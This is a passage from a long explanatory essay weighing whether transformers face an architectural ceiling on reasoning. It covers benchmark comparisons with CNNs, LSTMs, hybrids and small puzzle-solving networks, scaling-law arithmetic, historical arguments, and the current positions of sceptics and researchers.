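| Mixer-H/14 | MLP-Mixer | 300 million | 1,010 TPU-v3 core-days | 87.9% |
| NFNet-F4+ | CNN | 300 million | 1,860 TPU-v3 core-days | 89.2% |
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | 4 billion | 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours | 90.3% |
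| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 120,000 TPU-v4 core-hours | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 130,000 TPU-v4 core-hours | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 280,000 TPU-v4 core-hours | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pretrained transformers beat pretrained CNNs in a fair comparison. Their own comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because they took the transformers' scores from other papers and estimated their training compute from measured training speeds, and the NFNets had been optimised for the v4 chip. But the two families' results are so close that these details hardly affect the conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had reached a similar result by combining many known improvements to CNNs in one network, ConvNeXt, which competed well with vision transformers on several tasks.

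The order varies on other visual tasks. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested the same object detector with a CNN of 95 million weights and with a transformer of 97 million. The CNN led by 11 points on a common measure of detection accuracy on one set of aerial photographs, and the gap was smaller on a larger set. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared image networks, all trained on ImageNet at the same resolution, by swapping them into a model that answers questions about pictures. VMamba, which is based on a type of recurrent layer, did best overall.

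### Constants, exponents and floors

Comparisons at one budget don't show what happens at larger ones. For that, researchers fit a scaling law such as

L = E + k / xᵃ

where L is the loss, x is the training computation, and E, k and a are fitted numbers. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The constant k sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent a sets how quickly the curve falls.

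Suppose networks A, B and C have the same floor. A has a constant k = 1 and an exponent a = 0.10. B has the same exponent but a worse constant, k = 1.1. C has the same constant as A but a smaller exponent, a = 0.08. The table shows how much computation B and C need to match A.

| Computation for A | A's loss above the floor | Computation for B | Computation for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 1 |
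| 10,000 | 0.40 | 26,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.16 | 260,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

B always needs 2.6 times as much computation as A to reach the same loss, so a cheaper chip or a few months of progress could make up the difference. C needs the same amount as A in a small experiment, 10 times as much in the second row and 100 times as much in the third. C's loss keeps falling, and with enough computation it can match any loss that A reaches, though someone with a fixed budget might reasonably say that C has reached its limit.

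The order of the networks can also change as x grows. If C had a constant of 0.8, it would beat A until x reached about 70,000 and lose to it after that. Someone relying on a small experiment would therefore pick the wrong network for a large budget.

If a network had a real ceiling on average loss, its floor E would be higher. If C's floor were 0.2 above A's, no amount of computation would bring C's loss down to A's floor. Floors are hard to measure, though, because researchers have to extrapolate them from runs whose losses are still well above them. Even if the floors were equal, the networks could still differ on a rare kind of reasoning problem, because such problems hardly affect the average.

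### Text before and after the transformer

Convolutional networks were once competitive in language too. In 2017, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook built a convolutional translation system that scored 25.2 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training the system took 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Their base transformer scored 27.3 with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a third as much computation.

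In *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019), Felix Wu and colleagues presented a later convolutional network that computes a new filter at each position from the word there. It scored 29.7 on the same test, against 29.3 for a well-tuned transformer with about the same number of weights.

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In every domain, error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.07 for predicting words and about 0.3 for recognising speech. Better models in the same domain lowered the curve without making it noticeably steeper. These results gave some reason, at the time, to expect that architecture would affect only the constant in the power law.

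The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers that had the same number of weights. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did. After about 100 tokens, the LSTMs stopped benefiting from additional text, while the transformers kept improving through the whole passage of 1,024 tokens.

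This may explain the transformer's growing advantage. A larger model can use more distant and subtle clues, but an LSTM has to fit them all into its summary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that test whether the advantage grows. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing individual improvements from small models, the researchers could account for less than a tenfold gain.

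They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales and found different exponents, as with networks A and C. Most other changes they tested had roughly the same effect at every scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they could account for a gain of about 6,930 times, mostly from replacing LSTMs with transformers. That total depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also notes that the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the starting point. The result is compatible with that of Hestness and colleagues, who mainly compared older designs and varied the amount of data, not the total computation.

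An LSTM from the 1990s is also a poor representative of all recurrent networks. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), by Maximilian Beck and colleagues, compares transformers with xLSTM, an updated LSTM with a larger memory. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same computation throughout. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM, so an independent replication would be useful. But the finding suggests that recurrence did not cause the older LSTM's inefficiency.

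*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including transformers, dynamic convolutions and MLP-Mixers, and found that the best one could change with scale. Raschka gives a 2025 example, Mixture-of-Recursions, a transformer that adjusts how many times each token passes through a shared group of layers. The ordinary transformer was better at 135 million weights, but the new design matched it at larger sizes and often did better.

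### Looping at equal cost

Comparisons between looped and unlooped transformers depend on what researchers hold equal. A looped transformer uses a group of layers more than once, which adds computation without adding weights. If it beats an unlooped model with the same number of weights, the extra computation could be the whole reason. If researchers instead match the computation by removing layers, the looped model has fewer weights and may lose for that reason. *SMELT* (2026) cites one study that matched computation, in which using a layer r times was worth only about r^0.46 separate layers. Two passes were therefore worth about 1.4 layers, and the looped models did worse than the unlooped ones.

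*SMELT* matched its models on computation, total weights and the memory needed for earlier tokens at the same time. This is possible in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small dense networks, called experts, in each layer and uses only eight of them for each token. In one pair, the ordinary transformer had 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The other model ran its middle six layers twice. Its width was reduced to 1,056 to offset the computation added by the second pass, and it had 288 experts per layer to replace the weights lost by narrowing. The two models differed by 2.9% in computation per token and 0.4% in total weights.

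They trained such pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion weights, not counting the token tables. The fitted curves imply that looping saves 6.8 to 10% of the training computation needed for a given loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 14.7 to 18% at 10²¹. The curves' exponent was 0.250 with looping and 0.237 without it, so the advantage may keep growing. The estimated saving at 10²² FLOPs, which is beyond their data, is around 20%, but the range of uncertainty extends down to zero for two of the three types of model. The curves' floors differed by less than the error of the fit.

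Looping more than twice did worse with the same compute, because the researchers had to make the model even narrower. The gains were largest on code, and most benchmark scores improved by more than the lower loss would predict. A saving of up to 18% is useful to a company that spends billions on training, but it is far too small to determine whether transformers can reason.

### Models with little attention

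Many developers have tried to use only as much attention as a model needs, because the computation it requires rises steeply in long texts, while a recurrent layer requires the same amount for every token.

For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained transformer and recurrent models with 8 billion weights on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. A model made only of Mamba-2 recurrent layers matched the transformer on many tests but did worse at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. In one such test, the model is given a list of names and phone numbers and then has to give one person's number. A transformer can look back at the entry, but a recurrent model has to rely on a summary of the list that it made before the person was named.

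Adding dense layers and a few attention layers largely repaired this. The hybrid, with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 dense layers and 4 attention layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The paper's fitted curves suggest that this hybrid needs about 14% less training computation than a comparable model with full attention to reach the same performance. The Liquid AI model that combines short convolutions with attention is part of the same trend toward hybrids.

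MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released a hybrid model in early 2025 that used ordinary attention in only one layer out of eight, then returned to full attention for its M2 model later that year. According to its engineers, hybrids had done as well on standard benchmarks but were weaker at multi-step reasoning in larger models. The engineers did not publish a fully matched comparison. If they are right, average loss and standard benchmarks can miss a difference that matters for reasoning.

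### Small networks on grid puzzles

Some of the most direct comparisons on reasoning tasks use networks thousands of times smaller than a language model. In June 2025, the start-up Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights and two recurrent parts, one updating quickly and the other slowly. The model revises its answer several times. Sapient reported a score of 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles, and attributed much of the score to the two-part design.

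ARC Prize tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that an ordinary transformer of similar size, without any tuning, came within about 5 percentage points of the two-part design. Repeated revision mattered much more, with the first revision alone raising the score by 13 points. When ARC Prize trained the model only on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles, it still reached 31% on the public set, compared with 41% after the full training. Most of its ability was therefore specific to those puzzles. The model also learns a separate vector for each puzzle, so it can't attempt a new one without further training.

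Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly applies a single two-layer network to the puzzle, its current answer and its working notes. She tested one version that uses self-attention and another that mixes information across positions with a dense layer, as the MLP-Mixer does.

| Task | Grid | Self-attention | Dense mixing | HRM |
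|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 9 × 9 | 74.7% | 87.4% | 55.0% |
| Hard mazes | 30 × 30 | 85.3% | 0.0% | 74.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Up to 30 × 30 | 44.6% | 29.6% | 40.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Up to 30 × 30 | 7.8% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

The attention version had 7 million weights. The dense version had 5 million for Sudoku and 19 million for the larger grids, so the two versions were not exactly matched in weights or computation. Training for ARC took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. Sudoku and the mazes each had only 1,000 original training puzzles, although training also used many shuffled variations of the Sudokus.

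The reversal makes sense given how the two layers work. In Sudoku, the same cells always constrain one another because they share a row, column or box, so fixed connections are enough. In a maze, the relevant connections depend on where the walls are. Size also matters, because a table connecting every pair of positions has 6,561 entries for a 9 by 9 grid and 810,000 for a 30 by 30 grid. The dense version's 0% shows that it failed to learn from that training set, but other weights might still work.

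In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues presented the puzzles as pictures. They placed each grid on a larger canvas at varying sizes and positions, and used a vision transformer with 18 million weights to produce the output grid. They trained it only on ARC puzzles, then briefly on the examples in each test puzzle. One model solved 54.5% of the first version's public test puzzles, and a combination of several solved 60.4%, about the same as an average person. A convolutional network solved fewer than the transformer, but still a good share. HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model also use attention, so the improvement over them came largely from how the researchers presented the puzzles and trained the network.

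Other researchers have argued that architecture does impose a ceiling on these puzzles. They sorted 400 puzzles into nine categories and judged about 35% to be a poor match for transformers. They then fine-tuned a transformer on 302 of the puzzles. On 210 of those, it got over 80% of the cells right but under 10% of the complete grids. They took this as evidence that the network had learned local patterns but could not combine them.

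That transformer had only 1.7 million weights, about a tenth as many as the one used by Hu and colleagues. The gap between cell accuracy and grid accuracy also arises partly because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. A network that gets each cell right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole grid of 100 cells right only 0.6% of the time.

The researchers also reanalysed an independent experiment that trained a separate vision transformer on a million examples of each puzzle. Accuracy averaged 77.7% in the categories they considered a good match and 51.9% in the worst, so more data had apparently not removed the difference. But both sets of results come from transformers, so the low-scoring puzzles may be harder for any network. Much larger transformers, such as the preview of o3, have solved most puzzles of this type.

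### Starting weights

All these comparisons start each network from random weights or from pretraining on general data. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the difference between families remains when each network has starting weights suited to the task. To find these weights, the researchers used meta-learning, which had taught small CNNs to recognise sameness, on a total of 430 dense networks, CNNs, LSTMs and transformers.

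In the first task, a network gets some of 16 objects, each with four features such as colour and size, and has to work out a rule that separates them into two groups. The second uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network gets five examples of each of 20 new characters and has to classify more examples of them. Guessing would score 50% on the first task and 5% on the second. The table shows accuracy after 200 training steps from random weights, or after a single step from learned starting weights.

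| Network | Rules from 5 examples, random start | Rules from 5 examples, learned start | Omniglot, random start | Omniglot, learned start | Omniglot, start learned from ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 63.5% | 82.3% | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| CNN | 71.7% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

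When the networks started from learned weights instead of random ones, the gap between the best and worst network on the rule task shrank from about 8 points to 3.5, and with 15 examples it almost disappeared. On Omniglot, the transformer went from 62 points behind the CNN to 5. A dense network with learned starting weights also did slightly better than a CNN with random ones. A low score from a random start can therefore be due more to the starting weights than to what the architecture can learn.

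The learned starting weights did not help every network equally. The LSTM still reached only 26% on Omniglot. Architecture mattered more when the weights were learned from tasks less like the test. When they were learned only from ancient alphabets, the CNN kept most of its accuracy, while the transformer lost 34 points.

The networks were also very small. Most had layers 8 to 64 units wide, and the transformers had at most four layers. Bencomo and colleagues learned the size and direction of the training step along with the starting weights, so those weights alone may not explain the whole improvement. The method also needs many related tasks to learn from, so it replaces built-in structure with additional experience.

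In a third task, each network saw noisy examples of the remainder after dividing by some number and had to infer the function. After meta-learning on odd divisors up to 39, all four kinds of network did fairly well on even ones. But after meta-learning on divisors from 1 to 20, all four failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40.

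## Two arguments from history

Sceptics of transformers point out that dense and convolutional networks never became general reasoners, and they expect transformers to stall too. Their opponents reply that later models have overcome most of the limits critics have named so far, so future models will probably overcome the next one as well.

The simplest way to reason from past cases to the next one is Laplace's rule of succession. If the same thing has happened in all of n similar cases, and we know nothing else, the probability that it happens again is

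(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Two stalled families give a 75% chance that transformers will stall. Nine broken limits in a row would give a 91% chance that the tenth will break. Each side gets the answer it wants because it chose its own cases. The strength of either argument depends on whether its cases are alike and why each one turned out as it did.

### The case for a ceiling

Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. Before leaving, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." (quoted in *Transformer*). Byrnes, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, describes a school of thought in which language models may keep improving at some things but "will definitely always be bad at other things", including some very important ones.

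Neither of them relies on history alone. A historical argument for the same conclusion has these steps:

- Dense networks stalled before they reached general reasoning.
- Convolutional networks mastered vision without becoming general reasoners.
- Transformers stand to language as convolutional networks stand to vision.
- The architecture held the earlier families back, not a lack of data or computation.
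- Transformers will therefore stall too, however large they grow.

Byrnes made part of this case in 2020, arguing that no amount of computation would let a plain dense network do what a transformer does.

### Dense networks at the size of a language model

Work on dense networks stalled mostly because researchers lost interest. The networks kept improving when researchers gave them more data and computing power, as Bachmann and colleagues found with the CIFAR-10 photographs.

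However, nobody could have tested a plain dense network in the same way as a language model. GPT-3 processed up to 2,048 tokens at once and represented each one with 12,288 numbers, or about 25 million inputs in total. A dense layer with as many outputs as inputs would need about 633 trillion weights, 3,600 times GPT-3's total of 175 billion. Even a layer with only 12,288 hidden units would need 309 billion.

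So the architecture held dense networks back by making them impractical for long inputs. The solution was to reuse the same weights at every position. Transformers do this, and most of the weights in each transformer layer are still in a small dense network.

### What convolutional networks learned from

Most famous convolutional networks learned from labelled photographs. A network that can only name objects cannot show general reasoning, whatever its architecture.

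Smith and colleagues found that convolutional networks and vision transformers reached almost the same accuracy after pretraining on billions of labelled pictures. The transformers in that comparison didn't become general reasoners either. Transformers trained on text did much better at reasoning, so the difference between a photograph classifier and a language model must come largely from the data and the training objective.

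A fair test would train a convolutional network on trillions of words, then train it further to reason in writing, with the same budget as a leading language model. No one appears to have published such a run. The nearest evidence is mixed. The convolutional translation system that slightly outscored a transformer in 2019 computed its filters from the words, which an ordinary convolution doesn't do. A model with fixed filters can't select earlier words by their content, so it might well struggle with the phone-number test, as the pure Mamba-2 model did. But adding a few attention layers to Mamba-2 largely fixed that problem.

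### Is language just another domain?

The comparison between language and vision is the weakest step in the argument. Convolution favours patterns among neighbouring pixels, which suits pictures. Self-attention has no similar built-in bias towards language. Transformers also classify photographs, solve coloured-grid puzzles, and play Go at about the level of the best human players. Language is also an unusual domain because people use it to write about almost every other domain.

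Success in several domains doesn't prove generality. Convolutional networks worked for photographs, translation and Go, but each of those systems did only one job. The domains where transformers succeed may also have something in common. In a speech in Seoul on 12 October 2026, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but said this is because such tasks involve predictable sequences. Most information about the physical world, he said, is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

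The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute this version of the argument, but it mainly concerns predicting text, not attention. LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. According to *Transformer*, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. V-JEPA 2 is itself made of vision transformers.

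### The case that every limit falls

The opposing argument is that critics have repeatedly said some task was beyond neural networks, or transformers in particular, and later models have repeatedly managed it. On this view, later models will also overcome the next supposed limit unless it differs from the earlier ones in some important way.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made an informal version of the argument. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you would expect AGI by 2026 or 2027.

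The argument is strongest when used to put the burden of proof on the critic, who has to explain how a new limit differs from earlier limits that networks overcame. Even a mathematical proof may not be enough, because it usually shows only that a network can't do a task in one particular way, such as in a single pass, and the network may still be able to do it another way.

Supporters often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, systems with built-in human knowledge did well at first but later lost to "general methods that leverage computation".

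Byrnes pointed out in 2020 that this claim is about which methods do best, and doesn't imply that every general method will solve every problem given enough computation. The plain dense network, for example, is a general method, but it would need hundreds of trillions of weights to read a few pages. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models depend on human knowledge and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

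### Twelve limits and what removed them

The table lists twelve well-known limits. In this table, "added computation" means computation at the time of answering.

| Claimed limit | Kind of limit | Evidence | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or | Representational | Proof | Changed design: a hidden layer |
| Dense networks can't judge sameness for symbols whose inputs were never active | Learning | Proof | Changed design: one symbol table for all positions |
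| Dense networks are poor at classifying photographs | Cost | Accuracy scores | Size and data, on CIFAR-10 |
| CNNs can't learn whether two shapes are the same | Learning | Failed training runs | Training: pretraining or meta-learning |
| Go programs built on CNNs misjudge rings | Learning | Lost games | Nothing fully, though extra practice helped |
| LSTMs make little use of distant text | Cost | Measured loss | Changed design: attention or a larger recurrent memory |
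| Transformers of fixed depth can't track five cups at every length | Representational, as inputs grow | Proof that assumes a conjecture | Added computation: written steps or more loops |
| Transformers can't copy unseen symbols | Learning | Proof about early training, and experiments | Changed design: an extra number in each head (a partial fix) |
| Transformers can't learn long multiplication | Learning | Failed training runs | Training: gradual removal of the written working |
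| Language models can't finish long Tower of Hanoi puzzles | Unaided model only | Failed attempts | Added computation: software that corrects errors |
| Language models can't work out unfamiliar rules | Learning | ARC-AGI scores | Training, added computation and a better harness, in unknown proportions |
| Language models lose track after about 30 swaps | Disputed: architecture or learning | Test scores | Nothing yet, unless the model can call a solver |

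Size and data were the main remedy for only one limit in the table, the dense network's trouble with photographs. A changed design removed or reduced four of the limits, better training removed two, and added computation removed two more. The improvement on ARC-AGI had several causes, possibly including size, and two limits remain. These results don't support the idea that making the same network bigger always works. They fit Sutton's broader claim better, because long written reasoning and heavier training both use a lot of computation.

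The table also weakens the case for a ceiling. Six of the limits concern older kinds of network, and changing the design removed only three of those six. Those changes were modest. A network with a hidden layer is still a dense network, and a symbol table is a small addition to one. Attention helped with distant text, but so did an improved LSTM.

One commenter on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* gives architecture a larger role. The commenter claims to have concluded in 2015 that existing networks could reach general reasoning with enough computation if they gained one missing ability, which was to route information differently depending on the input. Plain dense networks lacked this ability, and transformers supplied it in 2017. The Tiny Recursive Model's results on mazes fit this account, since only the version with attention could solve them. But if fixed connections were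 the problem, the failure of dense networks is no reason to expect transformers to fail in the same way.

### Forgotten designs

A run of broken limits can also come from looking only at the designs that survived. Suppose researchers try 16 designs, and each has a 50% chance of getting past each of four limits by luck. On average, one design gets past all four. Anyone who looks only at that design sees a perfect record, but its chance of getting past a fifth limit is still 50%.

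Something like this happened with recurrent networks. Most researchers moved to transformers instead of training ever larger LSTMs, so LSTMs' trouble using text from much earlier in the input rarely appears on lists of limits that scale failed to overcome.

Unpopular approaches also get less money and attention, so it is hard to know how well they would have done. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated Chollet's complaint that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. Chollet made the remark in June 2024, so its republication in October 2026 is not evidence of what he thinks now.

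Symbolic AI is the oldest of the neglected approaches. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system that uses no neural network and searches for short programs to explain the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in the second version of ARC-AGI, using 30 seconds of processor time and about $0.000035 per puzzle. This score is low, but it roughly equals the three best results on the competition's private puzzles in 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural network that won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI, and their result is little evidence of how far such methods could go with a large budget.

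The limits that critics and developers argue about are also a biased sample. Most involve tasks with answers that a program can check, because those make convenient benchmarks. Companies can also train models on such tasks with automatic rewards. Few benchmarks test whether a model can complete a university degree or earn a living as a freelancer, so a long list of solved benchmarks is weaker evidence about those abilities.

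### A moving target

Another commenter on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* points out that people conflate several claims. One is that today's language models won't reach AGI just by getting larger. Another is that a transformer could reach AGI, but only with a training objective other than predicting text. A third is that a language model could, but only with a different architecture.

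The systems have changed a great deal since 2020. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, and people mostly used it without a long chain of thought. Current models write out long chains of reasoning and are also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which *Transformer* credits with much of their recent progress in reasoning and coding. Many mix attention with other kinds of layer, some loop their layers, and developers often give them tools and memory-management software. The claim that no system built around a transformer could prove an important new theorem has turned out to be wrong, but the 2020 claim that a bigger GPT-3 would still reason badly hasn't been clearly refuted.

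GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to decide who was right. According to ARC Prize, the model invented an algebraic shorthand for the games and used it to record where objects were and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, could fairly call this such a combination. But Astra scored 99.9% in a test without the code tools, so the network could invent and use a symbolic notation by itself.

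New designs blur the boundary further. 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026) promotes Mobius, a design from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own dense network, which stores much of the layer's knowledge. An early layer can't use knowledge stored in a later one until the model has written a token and started on the next. Mobius stores this knowledge in a shared pool that every layer can use.

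The article reports that Mobius produces answers nearly four times as efficiently as a transformer, with no loss of accuracy. Mobius also reached a similar score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 60% of the training data. It did twice as well on a few problems that required combining facts, but that test used a toy model. These are mostly gains in efficiency. If Mobius succeeds, one side could say that a new architecture replaced the transformer, and the other that the transformer improved again. 机器之心 concedes that two of the three faults it attributes to transformers, trouble with continual learning and with combining knowledge in new ways, are not specific to them.

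Some sceptics have tried to state in advance what evidence would count. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) lists simple tasks that leading models failed. In a sliding puzzle, several models moved pieces diagonally, against the rules. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum when 15 were enough. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same strategy. The author accepts that training on these tasks would fix the failures, and says that later success on them would be "zero evidence" of the ability to reach AGI.

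That can look like a way never to lose. The probability of a ceiling before a test is an average of the two probabilities one would assign afterwards:

P(ceiling) = P(fail) × P(ceiling | fail) + P(pass) × P(ceiling | pass)

If failing the tasks is evidence for a ceiling, passing them must be evidence against one. However, companies can train on the tasks once they are published. The author's rule is therefore reasonable for published tasks, but it wouldn't justify ignoring success on new tasks of the same kind that no developer had seen. Models have since improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, whose semi-private games were meant to be unfamiliar.

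### Was the transformer a leap?

The case for a ceiling assumes that families of network are clearly separate, while the opposing case is easier to make if they merge into one another. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, debated this online with several critics in 2025, arguing that technology often advances by jumps. Ruthenis's examples were the aeroplane, which nobody invented by gradually improving carriages, and the change from dense networks to transformers.

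The critics replied that there were many steps in between. Researchers had developed recurrent networks, LSTMs and connections that let information skip a layer. Attention had been helping translation systems for three years before the transformer appeared. The best models' prediction error didn't fall suddenly when transformers arrived, though it may have begun to fall faster. One critic also cited a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 changes together made training 15 times as fast, an average speedup of about 14% per change.

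Ruthenis withdrew the claim that technology has no continuous path from one design to another, but kept the main point. Cars replaced horses as the best way to get around, but they weren't developed by improving horses. Ruthenis expects AGI to come similarly from a line of research that is now out of favour. The critics answered that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, so even this change of design didn't cause a sudden jump in performance.

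Both sides can be right because they were measuring different things. Performance can improve smoothly while one design replaces another, so a smooth scaling curve doesn't show that transformers will remain the best design. Even if another design has to replace them, progress won't necessarily stop visibly first.

### What the sceptics say now

Byrnes held his 2020 doubts with very low confidence. One was that a transformer's fixed number of layers would prevent it from improving an answer by thinking for longer. Models that write out their reasoning have largely overcome this. Another was that a transformer could not form new concepts and add them permanently to its knowledge. This is harder to settle, because the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contained a new construction, but a released model's weights normally stay fixed, so the model doesn't permanently learn from its own discoveries.

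Byrnes has since warned readers not to assume that he still holds those early views. In a 2023 post he again put a low probability on language models transforming the world, mainly on theoretical grounds. In June 2026 he wrote that he basically stood by that post, though he regretted using the word "plateau". He has kept many of his reasons private because he fears that publishing them could speed up the development of dangerous AI, so other people can't check them.

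In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun still considers large language models a dead end, and he repeated in Seoul that the next breakthrough will come from elsewhere. He wants AI to have a world model, an internal account of how things work that lets it predict the results of its actions.

The evidence on whether such a model can emerge from predicting sequences is mixed. *Transformer* describes a 2022 experiment in which a small GPT learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and came to represent the board internally, though it had never seen the board or the rules. In a later experiment, transformers learned to give almost flawless driving directions in New York City, but their internal map contained impossible routes. A network can therefore predict well even when its model of the world is badly flawed.

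Chollet has revised his position, at least in part, as new evidence has come in. In December 2024, he accepted that OpenAI's o3 could do something that earlier language models could not. He was also an early reviewer of ARC Prize's September 2026 post describing Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization". ARC Prize now wants its next benchmarks to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI system can improve itself. Its warning about near-perfect scores came before Astra's result, which counts against any accusation that it changed its standard in response.

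Marcus has made the longest-running case. His 1998 argument about symbols concerned a specific failure to generalise, and in 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. By November 2026 his emphasis had shifted to economics. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) mainly argues that training costs too much, competition keeps prices low and unreliable models don't earn enough to repay the investment. He allows that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of spending. That might be right, but it wouldn't show a ceiling on reasoning, because a network could reason well and still lose money for the company that trained it.

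### Leaving to build something else

Several researchers have made career choices based on their doubts. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning at OpenAI, left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. The company says it is developing architectures that scale better than transformers, as well as new learning methods, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. In August, 机器之心 reported that Tworek and Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini models, had both called the transformer the biggest bottleneck to AGI.

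David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind until 2026. In April he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has also raised over $1 billion. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, raised $13.5 million in March to combine language models with symbolic methods. Louis Castricato felt he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

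These people know the technology well, and some gave up senior jobs. But founders have to persuade investors that the large labs have missed something, so their public statements aren't neutral evidence. They also disagree about what is missing. Only Tworek mainly blames the transformer architecture. Silver wants systems to learn from a different source of experience, LeCun wants them to predict something different, and Cao wants them to manipulate explicit concepts. A transformer could be part of any of the systems the other three want.

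The large labs are also looking for new designs. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that after years of scaling "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to the publication Transformer.

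### How long a replacement might take

Even if transformers have a ceiling, AGI might not be far off. In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that sceptics often move too quickly from "AGI needs a new paradigm" to "AGI is a long way off".

Alexander estimated the delay with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came a years ago, the rule gives the probability of another within t years as

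t / (t + a)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally important advance is therefore 25% within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance that large has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Progress could be fast once it arrives. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building larger models, and the labs now have the computers to run them.

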